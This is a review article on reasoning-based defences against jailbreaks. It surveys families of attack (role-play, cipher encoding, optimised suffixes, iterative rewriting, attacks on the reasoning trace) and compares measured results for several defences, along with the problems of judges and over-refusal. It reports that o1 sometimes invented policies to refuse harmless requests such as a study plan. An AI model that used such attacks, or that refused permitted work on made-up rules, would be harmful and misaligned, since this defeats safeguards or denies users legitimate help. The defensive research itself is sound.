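# Reasoning-based defences against jailbreaks: robustness across attack types and effects on general capability

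## Jailbreaks, reasoning models and how defences are measured

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a language model produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. Reasoning-based defences, one of several kinds, make the model write out reasoning about safety before or while it answers. Developers expect a model to refuse disguised harmful requests if it first works out what they are for. Researchers study whether the safety gains hold across different kinds of jailbreak, and whether the model stays as capable and helpful on ordinary tasks.

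### Reasoning models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its final answer. The user may or may not see the trace. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as *T, A = M(x, C)*, where the model *M* takes a prompt *x* and its context *C* and returns a trace *T* and an answer *A*.

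OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the survey's standard examples of reasoning models. They have almost the same structure as earlier chat models and differ because of further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training a model on example prompts and responses, which here include long reasoning traces. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training reinforces those that score well. For mathematics or code, the rule can simply check the final answer.

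Writing a reasoning trace uses computing power, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits the technique with particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science. A model's reasoning budget is the number of tokens it may or must use for its trace. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tests the hope that a larger budget would also make models safer, by letting them recognise more harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones.

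### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests directly, without first reasoning about safety. It trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until the model refuses those requests and similar ones.

An attacker can keep the harmful aim of a request and change its form. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats this as a failure of invariance, in which the output shifts away from refusal even though the intent is the same. Many jailbreaks also break the request up. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *DoubtProbe* that such prompts avoid stating the harmful task as one coherent instruction but keep enough of its parts for the model to reassemble it.

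Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed an explanation for jailbreaks in 2023 that the field still uses, and *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) restates it. They argued that safety training has two weaknesses. First, a model is also trained to be helpful, and a prompt can bring that aim into conflict with safety. Second, safety training generalises less widely than the model's ability to understand text, so the model can understand some inputs that are unlike anything it learned to refuse. They called this second weakness mismatched generalisation.

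Reasoning could make a model either more or less vulnerable to jailbreaks. In its reasoning trace, the model can restate a disguised request in plain terms, which refusal training covers well. But a better reasoner can also understand disguises that a weaker model could not, and Wang and colleagues describe attacks with complex ciphers that work for this reason. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

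### Families of attack

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work in a similar way. Authors group jailbreaks differently, but most lists contain the following families.

- Role-play attacks give the model a persona or a fictional setting in which its safety rules supposedly do not apply. The text is ordinary fluent language, so a filter that looks for odd formatting finds nothing.
- Encoding and obfuscation attacks put the request into another form, such as a cipher, computer code or a poem. Attacks in languages that safety training covered thinly exploit a similar gap.
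- Optimised suffixes are strings that a search algorithm adds to a request because they raise the chance of compliance. Many look like gibberish. Some searches need access to the model's internals, though the resulting string may also work on other models.
- Iterative rewriting uses a second language model to rephrase the request repeatedly, with the target's replies as feedback. *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of jailbreak research, lists separately the attacks that steer a model gradually over several turns of conversation.
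- Many-example prompts fill a long input with demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour. Success rises with the number of demonstrations, according to *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026).
- Attacks on the reasoning itself take advantage of the trace. Some steer it past the point where the model would have weighed the harm; others bury the request in a puzzle, and the model solves the puzzle without recognising what it has assembled.

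### Three kinds of reasoning-based defence

The first kind trains the model on safety reasoning. The best-known example is OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Among later methods, STAR-1 uses only 1,000 example traces, while others add RL or train the model to prefer better traces over worse ones.

A second approach leaves the model's parameters unchanged and inserts text while the model is answering. The insertion may be as small as a five-word reminder about safety at the start of the trace. It may also be a repeated check. One method that Ri and colleagues tested stops every 32 tokens, has the model judge whether the text so far is harmful, and discards the latest piece if so.

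Other defences are separate systems that reason about a request from outside the model they protect. GuardReasoner, a guard model covered in Wang and colleagues' survey, was trained on 127,000 samples containing 460,000 reasoning steps. Yin and colleagues' DoubtProbe converts a request into a structured outline, reconstructs the request from the outline alone, and compares the two versions, since a disguised request tends to lose some of its content in the process. A second branch checks the original wording directly. The protected model can start its answer in the meantime, but the system withholds the text until the checks are finished.

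Training a model to resist jailbreaks can damage its unrelated skills. A defence outside the model avoids this because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it can block harmless requests and add delay.

### Attack success, over-refusal and ability

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that the model complies with. Some papers instead report the defence success rate, which is 100% minus the ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this definition of ASR leaves much unspecified. An ASR is usually the share of attempted harmful goals that an attacker achieved, but papers differ in how many tries they allow per goal.

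Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the second sampled only one. If a request succeeds on 1% of tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, so the two scores are weak evidence of which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to an older chat model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. The best elaborate attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, under a different judge.

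An ASR is meaningful only relative to a set of prompts and a number of tries. The same earlier study included ten "harmful" requests about political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that two were clearly harmless, and that the rest were borderline. A test set can also be too easy. Ri and colleagues left out standard sets of harmful prompts because current models score near the limit on them, and used 2,500 harder ones.

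The attack success rate (ASR) also doesn't measure how a model responds to harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. The second measure is therefore the over-refusal rate (ORR), the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Its test sets consist largely of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, for instance because they contain an alarming word.

Researchers usually measure ASR on disguised prompts and ORR on plain ones, so even the two rates together can miss refusals of harmless prompts that are disguised. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes to four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first in plain text and then under one character-level encoding. They call the difference between the refusal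 rates for harmful and harmless requests the harm gap. A gap near zero means that refusal no longer depends on whether the request is harmful.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 points | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 points | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
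| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 points | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 points | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

All four models look about equally safe when tested only on encoded harmful prompts, but Llama does so because it refused nearly every prompt in that format, harmful or not. The size of the effect depends on the encoding, and Llama's gap was 18 points with a second one. Blanket refusal of encoded text is not obviously wrong, since few ordinary users write that way, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on it. Their result shows that a fall in ASR on one attack family may reflect a refusal of the format.

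Researchers use capability benchmarks to estimate a different loss, the safety tax, which is the drop in performance on ordinary tasks caused by safety training. These benchmarks are sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming or general knowledge, mostly with answers that a program can check. Researchers compare a model's scores before and after the training. Because mathematics problems seldom sound dangerous, a model can keep its full score in algebra and still refuse to answer a nurse who asks about overdoses.

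### The judges behind the numbers

Most studies use an automated judge to label responses, rather than having people read every one. The judge is either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general chat model with grading instructions. Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that early studies used a cruder method, counting any response that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if its content was useless.

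Judges embody different ideas of success. Some ask only whether a response shows the harmful behaviour, while others grade how specific and convincing it is. Mu ran six of them on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. On the harder set, which left out explicit refusals, the best judge matched the human label 95.2% of the time and another managed 85.5%. The second figure flatters that judge, because successful attacks were rare in the set: of the responses it marked as successes, people had marked about a third as failures. (The winning judge had a possible advantage, since its makers also built one of the two datasets.)

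Judges can also miss successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human votes on 596 responses. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the successful attacks but also flagged some failed attacks as successful. Three chat-model judges caught between 6% and 65%. When Gao added harmless framing around harmful text without changing the text itself, each chat-model judge reversed its verdict in at least 57% of cases. The same weakness could make a defence look effective when it only makes answers sound more careful.

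The most negative result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human-checked labels and found average judge accuracy only slightly above chance. This is hard to reconcile with Mu's figures. Selection explains part of the difference, because the audit included only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. But Mu's harder set also excluded refusals. The target models were different, and so was the labelling rule, because the audit counted a willing answer as harmful even if its content was wrong. Judge accuracy seems to depend heavily on which model wrote the responses.

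For a comparison of defences, that dependence is the real problem. Let α be the true rate of successful attacks, TPR the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, a judge that is right 80% of the time on each can still produce different measured rates. With a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, the measured ASR is 46%. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second, it is 60%, so two equally safe systems appear 14 points apart. Reasoning-based defences are exposed to this error because they can change the length and style of answers, which may change the judge's error rates.

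Using several judges helps somewhat. Ri and colleagues had four classifiers label each final answer as refusal or compliance, and required three votes for a refusal when they needed a single label. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports results under more than one judge after finding that the judges' verdicts on individual responses were only moderately correlated. However, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. Small differences in ASR, especially between papers that use different judges, therefore deserve little weight.

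### What "persist" and "intact" mean

A claim that safety gains persist can mean three things. The weakest is that the average ASR across several attack families falls. This average can hide large differences between benchmarks. Yin and colleagues report that DoubtProbe cut one model's average ASR from 23.7% to 3.3%, but the remaining rate was 10% on one benchmark and 0.1% on another. A stricter meaning is that the ASR falls in every family tested, including unseen attacks, which are of a kind absent from the defence's training data (papers call them out-of-distribution). The strictest is that the defence resists adaptive attacks, which someone designs or adjusts to target that defence. Tests on a fixed set of old jailbreaks cannot establish resistance to adaptive attacks, however many families the set contains.

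A defence leaves capability intact if benchmark scores stay the same, within the noise of the test, and the ORR on the same harmless prompts does not rise. Either condition can fail while the other holds, so benchmark scores alone are not enough to show that capability is intact.

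## First experiments: training models to reason about safety rules

The claim that safety reasoning generalises where refusal training does not comes from work published in late 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) made it for the company's o-series reasoning models. Two academic teams then trained open-weight models in similar ways, which let them compare the same model with and without the new training. Their papers are *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) and *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

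### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI blamed the failures of earlier models on two features of their safety training. The models had to answer immediately, even in difficult cases, and they never saw the written safety policy, so they had to infer it from examples that developers had used it to label. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy, which OpenAI calls the safety specification, and trains the model to apply it in the reasoning trace. The training has five steps.

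1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It collects prompts on sensitive subjects, sorted by category. For each one it places the relevant part of the specification in the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message), and the model writes a trace that refers to the specification, followed by an answer.
3. A reward model, which also has the specification, grades these outputs, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
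4. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text: the user's prompt, the trace and the answer.
5. In a final stage of RL, the model answers prompts without the specification in front of it, while the reward model scores the results with the specification at hand.

Deleting the specification from the training prompts makes the model learn it. The traces still cite the specification's rules, so the model can reproduce the traces only if it has learned those rules. Researchers call this technique context distillation. Nobody has to write traces or answers by hand, which makes the method cheaper to scale than training that relies on human labels.

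OpenAI published a sample trace in which o1 received a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The model decoded the message, concluded that the user wanted help with evading the police, reviewed the policy on illicit behaviour and refused. In this example, reasoning prevented mismatched generalisation, in which a model understands a request in an unusual format but fails to apply its safety training to it.

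OpenAI also ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. According to the paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese-language commentary *LLMs之o3*, fine-tuning on traces provides a strong starting point and RL then refines the reasoning. The introduction also reports strong generalisation to unseen safety scenarios, but gives no figures for either finding.

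Later work has questioned parts of the method. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that models generalise better from varied examples than from a fixed list of rules. It instead applies RL to reasoning about safety scenarios that the model generates itself, and reports safer behaviour and less over-refusal. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that models trained by deliberative alignment can keep unsafe behaviour from their base model.

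### Results for OpenAI's models

OpenAI's main evidence came from two public benchmarks. StrongREJECT applies common jailbreak techniques to a set of harmful requests. OpenAI's score, goodness@0.1, measures how safe the model's answers are under the 10% of techniques that work best on each request, so a model gets no credit for resisting weak attacks. XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe questions that contain alarming words. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the two benchmarks taken together, with fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals. Safety training often reduces one of these problems but makes the other worse.

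In the system card for o1, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI (2024) reported that on text requests o1 improved on GPT-4o much more at avoiding unsafe output than at answering safe questions. On a difficult set of harmful requests, o1 avoided unsafe output 92% of the time, against 71.3% for GPT-4o. On XSTest, o1 answered 94% of the safe questions and GPT-4o answered 92.4%, a difference of four questions out of 250. When requests combined text and images, however, o1 answered 96% of the harmless ones, against 48% for GPT-4o, but its safety score on the harmful ones was slightly lower, at 96% against 99%.

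The system card for o3-mini, a smaller model that also had deliberative alignment, contains a fuller set of jailbreak scores. OpenAI (2025) compared it with o1-mini and an updated GPT-4o:

| Test (1 is the best score) | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, goodness@0.1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Jailbreaks found in ChatGPT traffic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Public jailbreaks added to standard harmful requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
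| Jailbreaks written by human testers | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Difficult harmful requests | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| XSTest, safe questions answered | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Only one of the four jailbreak tests, StrongREJECT, separates the reasoning models from GPT-4o. The other three were too easy to show a difference. On the over-refusal test XSTest, o3-mini was no better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's XSTest score fell from 0.924 in the first system card to 0.88 in the second, although both nominally tested the same model. That drop is larger than o1's lead over GPT-4o in the first card, so the evidence that deliberative alignment reduces over-refusal on text is weak.

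Reasoning about rules can lead a model to refuse when no rule requires it. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over about 100,000 o1 responses to synthetic prompts and found 91 (0.09%) in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one example, a user asked for a study plan for a university application, but o1's reasoning drifted to academic cheating and it declined to help.

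Human testers also judged the reasoning models safer. They sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, o1 and a late version of o3-mini without knowing which was which. Other testers reviewed the conversations and judged o1 safer than GPT-4o in 82.8% of comparisons. But o1 refused 63.5% of the prompts, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o, and OpenAI noted that some of the prompts did not call for a refusal. Some of o1's advantage may therefore come from refusing more often.

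None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their safety data and in o1's large-scale RL on general reasoning. A model could do better on StrongREJECT because it reasons about policy, because it understands requests better in general, or because its developers trained it on more and newer jailbreaks. The ablations isolate the effect better because they vary the method itself. The academic experiments are better still because they start from the same model and the same harmful requests.

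### Unused safety knowledge in refusal-trained models

Wang, Qin and colleagues began by asking why refusal training fails on unseen attacks. The model might lack the knowledge to recognise a disguised request as harmful, or might have that knowledge but not use it. To find out, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model without prior chat training, on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The larger of their two training sets had 5,000 harmful and 30,000 ordinary examples.

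They then tested the model on plain harmful requests and on four kinds of attack that were not in the training data. Jailbreak Chat is a collection of role-play prompts from the internet. Self Cipher prompts the model to behave as if it were communicating in a secret code. Past Tense turns the request into a question about history, and Persuasive Attack surrounds it with arguments for complying. When the model gave its single most likely answer, it refused nearly all the plain requests but complied with 45.5% to 92% of the disguised ones.

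The ASR fell by an average of 60% when the researchers sampled 128 answers to each prompt and scored only the best one. With only eight samples, it fell from 45.5% to 20.5% on Jailbreak Chat and from 92% to 64% on Persuasive Attack. Wang, Qin and colleagues concluded that the model has enough safety knowledge to handle these attacks, but that refusal training fails to bring it out consistently.

That conclusion is plausible, but the sampling result supports it less than it seems to. A model that refused a prompt at random on only 3% of tries would still have about a 98% chance of refusing at least once in 128, so an occasional refusal doesn't prove that the model understood the request. Repeated sampling also favours the defender here, whereas in practice the attacker is usually the one who can try again and keep the answer they want.

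A second line of evidence came from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how a model trained on one kind of data performs on another. Wang, Qin and colleagues used an informal version of a classic bound:

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d(p_train, p_test) + λ.

Here ε_train and ε_test are the error rates, in this case the ASR, on familiar and unfamiliar attacks. d measures how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie in the model's internal representations, and λ is an error that training cannot remove. Refusal training makes ε_train small, but if the model represents disguised requests very differently from plain ones, d is large and the bound still allows a large ε_test.

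The researchers plotted the model's internal activity. In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from ordinary requests, but disguised harmful requests were mixed in with the ordinary ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned superficial cues for refusal, such as the typical wording of a harmful request. The plots are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it, because they do not show which features the model used to decide whether to refuse.

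### Reasoning with guidelines

Wang, Qin and colleagues proposed a remedy that resembles the fine-tuning half of deliberative alignment. GPT-4o followed a set of guidelines to write reasoning traces and refusals for the harmful requests. One model checked that each trace followed the guidelines, and another checked that the answer was a refusal. The researchers then removed the guidelines from the prompts and fine-tuned on the rest, without using RL.

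Unlike OpenAI's specification, the guidelines contain no policy on weapons or fraud. Instead, they instruct the model to think in several steps, consider more than one path, pause to reflect, and give its reasoning so far a safety score between 0 and 1. Before answering, the model must check its lowest score and refuse if that score warrants it.

The table gives the ASR for refusal training and for guideline-based reasoning, with the larger training set and one answer per prompt. It also includes PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

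| Attack | 8B, refusal training | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusal training | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Self Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past Tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasive Attack | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

Across the four fixed kinds of unseen attack, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell by about 45 percentage points for the smaller model and 54 for the larger. The ASR fell in every row, which meets the stricter of the two meanings of generalisation that concern fixed attacks. Reasoning nearly eliminated successful attacks of two kinds, but the larger model still complied with more than a third of the persuasive prompts and more than half of the PAIR prompts.

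Training on more refusal data did not substitute for training on reasoning. When Wang, Qin and colleagues moved from their smaller training set (800 harmful examples) to the larger one, the refusal-trained 8B model became more vulnerable to Jailbreak Chat, from 31.5% to 45.5%, and to two of the other three attacks. The model trained on reasoning became less vulnerable to all four attacks.

An ablation with the smaller set best shows what the reasoning contributes. Training on traces without reflection or scores cut the ASR on Self Cipher from 50% to 2.5%, but the ASR on Jailbreak Chat was 30%, barely below the 31.5% for refusal training. Adding reflection and scoring lowered the Jailbreak Chat ASR to 11%, and requiring the model to base its answer on the score lowered it to 4.5%. Without that requirement, a model could rate its own reasoning as completely unsafe and still write the harmful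 answer. Recognising harm in the trace and acting on it are evidently separate skills, so the training has to cover both.

The researchers noticed that most successful PAIR attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios, so they added a guideline about this to the prompt at inference time. The ASR fell from 68% to 14% for the 8B model and from 58% to 4% for the 70B model. The same guideline barely helped the refusal-trained models. This shows that a model trained to reason can use new guidelines. It isn't evidence about unseen attacks, because the researchers wrote the guideline after studying the attack.

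The result that most weakens the claim about reasoning is a comparison with two defences that don't use it, latent adversarial training and representation rerouting, which both work on a model's internal representations. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, guideline-based reasoning reduced the ASR on Persuasive Attack from 32% to 26%, while the other two methods reduced it to 2% and 4%. On Past Tense, both reached 2%, compared with 6% for reasoning. Reasoning was therefore not the only way to fix the poor generalisation of refusal training in these experiments, or the most effective. Wang, Qin and colleagues suggest combining the approaches.

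They also tested coding, mathematics and tool use. With the larger training set, the 8B model averaged 51.4% after reasoning training and 49.1% after refusal training, while the 70B model averaged 76.2% and 73.5%. The 70B model's gains came from coding and tool use, and both of its mathematics scores were between one and two points lower than with refusal training. Because these figures compare two kinds of safety training, they provide little evidence about the safety tax, which would require a comparison with a model that had the same helpful training and no safety training. The evaluation also did not test over-refusal, an important gap for a method that filters its safety examples for refusals.

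### Safety markers inside the trace

Zhu and colleagues built safety checks into the model's reasoning trace. After each step, the model writes a marker they call a pivot token, which classifies the step as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. An unsafe mark is meant to make the model change its reasoning before it answers.

To create the training data, DeepSeek-R1-70B wrote traces for ordinary instructions and for harmful ones, with a reminder to keep safety in mind. Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, then supplied more accurate markers for the individual steps. The first part of the training is ordinary fine-tuning on these traces. The second, Contrastive Pivot Optimization, concentrates on the markers. If P(t⁺) is the probability that the model gives to the correct marker and P(t⁻) the probability it gives to the opposite one, the training minimises

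L = −log σ(log P(t⁺) − log P(t⁻)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expression simplifies to −log [P(t⁺) / (P(t⁺) + P(t⁻))]. When the two markers are equally likely, the loss is 0.69. When the correct one is nine times as likely, it is 0.11. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its effort over every word of a trace, and this term adds pressure at the few points where the model judges its own reasoning.

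The main test used the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench with three attacks: PAIR, suffixes optimised with GCG, and hand-written role-play jailbreaks. Across six open-weight chat models, the average ASR fell from 61% to 5%. The weakest result was for Vicuna-7B, an older model, which still complied with 37% of the hand-written jailbreaks, down from 92%.

Comparison with other defences shows why such a test should include several types of attack. A filter that rejects improbable text held the ASR of the suffix attack to 4% or less on every model, but did practically nothing against the other two attacks. An earlier form of fine-tuning, which mixes safety examples without reasoning into the training data, was a stronger defence and lowered the average ASR to about 15%. Conventional training therefore provides much of the 56-point improvement over an undefended model, and reasoning adds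 roughly 10 points.

Zhu and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed on four of the models. The average ASR was 57% without a defence and 22% after training on traces without markers. Adding the markers reduced it to 15%, and Contrastive Pivot Optimization to 7%. As in the guideline experiments, the traces helped more once the model had to commit to a verdict.

The team applied the same training to three models that already wrote reasoning traces. They also tried a safety prompt without training, and tried preventing the trained model from reasoning before it answered. The figures below are averages over the three attacks.

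| Model | Original | Safety prompt only | Trained | Trained, reasoning cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 48% | 44% | 11% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 51% | 21% | 8% | 11% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 37% | 3% | 8% |

The high rates in the first column show that the ability to reason did not by itself protect these models. More surprisingly, the last column shows that the models kept most of their resistance when the trace was cut off, which shortened responses from several hundred words to about thirty. Most of the benefit seems to come from the training, and only a few points from the reasoning the model writes when a request arrives. Later experiments directly tested the effect of longer thinking.

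Zhu and colleagues say the training preserved general ability, and the losses are small. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 79.1% to 77.3% and DeepSeek-R1-32B from 80.3% to 79.1%, while DeepSeek-R1-7B gained a point. But DeepSeek-R1-32B scored lower on all seven benchmarks and lost more than four points on a set of difficult science questions. These benchmarks cover knowledge, reading and common sense, and none requires long mathematical work or programming, where damage to a reasoning model would matter most. On XSTest, the Qwen and Mistral models answered about as many safe questions as before, and the share that Qwen2.5-14B fully answered rose by 4.8 points.

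Both academic teams also used closely related models in training and evaluation. Wang, Qin and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3 to select refusals for training and then to calculate the ASR. Zhu and colleagues used a version of Llama Guard to tag the steps and a version of it to judge the JailbreakBench responses. A model trained this way may learn to produce whatever the classifier accepts, including responses it accepts by mistake. Zhu and colleagues' second benchmark, HarmBench, offers a partial check because it has its own classifier. On HarmBench, the trained models' ASR was close to zero for two simpler attacks and averaged about 10% for two stronger ones, PAIR and AutoDAN.

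### Attacks chosen in advance

In each of these projects, the people who built the defence also chose the attacks, and most of the attacks were not adapted to the defence. OpenAI described its evaluations as tests against known jailbreaks. On JailbreakBench, Zhu and colleagues used transferred attacks, which are prompts prepared against a different model. This matters especially for optimised suffixes, which a search tunes to the parameters of a particular model. Almost any further training changes those parameters, so an ASR of 0% on old suffixes does not show what a new search against the defended model would find.

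Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raised the same point about o1 in *On Deliberative Alignment*. He thought the method worked well for its purpose and that most jailbreaks in circulation would fail against a model that stopped to ask what the user really wanted. But those jailbreaks had been designed for models that did not deliberate, and he expected new attacks aimed at o1's reasoning. He also noted that the method teaches compliance with a written policy, so any fault in the policy, or in the model that applies it, carries over into the result.

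OpenAI let people attack the new models freely once, in January 2025, when it put a late version of o3-mini on the Gray Swan Arena, a public site where people compete to jailbreak models. It reported average attack success rates of 4.0% against GPT-4o, 3.7% against o1-mini, 3.6% against o3-mini and 1.9% against o1. These rates are not comparable with StrongREJECT scores, because they average over whatever users tried, and a success had to trigger two automated checks. Still, o3-mini had scored about twice as high as GPT-4o on StrongREJECT, but was only slightly harder to jailbreak when people could change their approach. Only o1 was clearly harder to jailbreak. Deliberative alignment alone does not explain o1's lead, because all three reasoning models belong to the series OpenAI trained with it.

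## Later defences tested against several kinds of attack

By mid-2025, automated attacks could defeat the first reasoning-based defences. In *ARMOR*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran two such attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and Adversarial Reasoning, on 50 harmful requests. Both repeatedly rewrite the prompt. OpenAI's o1 complied with none of the requests in plain form, but with 44% under AutoDAN-Turbo and 66% under Adversarial Reasoning. The rates were 50% and 58% for o3-mini, and 44% and 88% for an open-weight model trained on the STAR-1 traces.

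Several teams proposed new defences in late 2025 and 2026. They disagree about why the earlier ones failed, and each team based its defence on its own explanation.

### Finding the request behind the disguise

Zhao and colleagues observe that every jailbreak hides a harmful goal. They checked the reasoning traces of two earlier defences, STAIR and STAR-1, and found that the models had often misidentified that goal. Their own defence, ARMOR, gives Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt containing a safety policy and a "strategy library", a list of known disguises with definitions and examples. It trains the model to pick the strategy that best fits the user's prompt, use it to infer the underlying request, and check that request against the policy.

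The training set had 15,000 harmful examples, 10,000 harmless ones and 25,000 examples of general help. The researchers randomly dropped irrelevant strategies from the library during training so the model would learn to consult the library instead of memorising it. They then trained the model to prefer better reasoning steps, with GPT-4o grading each step against a known correct answer.

ARMOR complied with two of 50 requests (4%) under AutoDAN-Turbo and four of 50 (8%) under Adversarial Reasoning, compared with 96% and 98% for the original Qwen model. On fixed collections of jailbreaks, its attack success rate (ASR) was 1.6% for PAIR prompts and 0.3% for WildJailbreak, a large set of disguised requests. ARMOR was trained on other prompts from both sources, so neither result measures performance on unseen attacks.

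A better test used four strategies missing from the library: scrambled text, fake citations, indirect references to the harmful goal, and requests disguised as programming tasks. ARMOR's ASR was at most 1% on each. It fell to zero only after the researchers added the four strategies to the library, although the paper's abstract reports zero as the rate on unseen strategies. Without any library, the ASR on the programming disguise (CodeAttack) was 20%.

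The library helps little if a model has not learned to apply it. Giving o1 the same library and policy lowered its ASR on WildJailbreak only from 26.3% to 25.0%. Zhao and colleagues assume that attackers can't read or change the system prompt, and they did not test an attacker who knows which disguises are in the library.

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) doubt that a model can reliably find the intent in a well-disguised request, and argue that the harm is easier to see in the answer. Their method, Answer-Then-Check, has the model summarise in one to five sentences the answer it would give, even if that answer is harmful. The model then checks the summary against safety policies and either answers in full or refuses. The user sees only the full answer or the refusal.

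The training set contains 80,426 examples. About 35,000 are harmful requests and 45,000 are harmless ones, and most in both groups are disguised. The disguises come from WildJailbreak and from three attack methods, PAIR, GPTFuzzer (which mutates jailbreak templates) and PAP (which uses persuasion). A model without safety training wrote the harmful answers, and another model condensed them into summaries.

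Cao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests, with Llama Guard as the judge. Fine-tuning cut the ASR from 86% to 4% for GPTFuzzer and from 35% to 3% for PAP. Three other attacks were not in the training data:

- TAP, which searches over a tree of rewrites, fell from 58% to 15%.
- ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and nests them in harmless scenarios, fell from 34% to 12%.
- DeepInception, which uses layered fiction, fell from 48% to under 1%.

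The weakest result was for PAIR, at 30%, even though the model had trained on PAIR prompts. PAIR writes new prompts against each target, so training on old ones offers limited protection. In a version with added reinforcement learning (RL), the PAIR figure fell to 3%.

Two comparisons show how much of this comes from drafting an answer. The first used only WildJailbreak data, with Qwen2.5-7B. The ASR for TAP was 59% after ordinary fine-tuning on 262,000 examples and 26% after Answer-Then-Check training on 63,000. But ordinary fine-tuning did better on GPTFuzzer, with an ASR of 1% compared with 31% for Answer-Then-Check. Variety in the training data also mattered. Adding examples from the other three attack methods lowered Answer-Then-Check's ASR to 2% on GPTFuzzer and to 14% on TAP, which was not in the training data.

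For the second comparison, Cao and colleagues used the same prompts to build their own version of deliberative alignment, which reasons about the request instead of a draft answer. Its ASR was 15% on PAIR prompts prepared against another model and 4% on PAP, compared with 10% and 3% for Answer-Then-Check. This is the most direct test of their explanation, and it suggests that judging a draft works better than judging the request, but only by a few percentage points.

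The RL version also rewards the model for writing a safe draft. On a 0-to-100 scale, the average safety score of the drafts rose from 79 to 99.5. A harmless draft cannot reveal that a request is harmful, so the strongest version probably relies less on the original mechanism and more on recognising the harmful request before writing the draft.

### Training models to correct their reasoning

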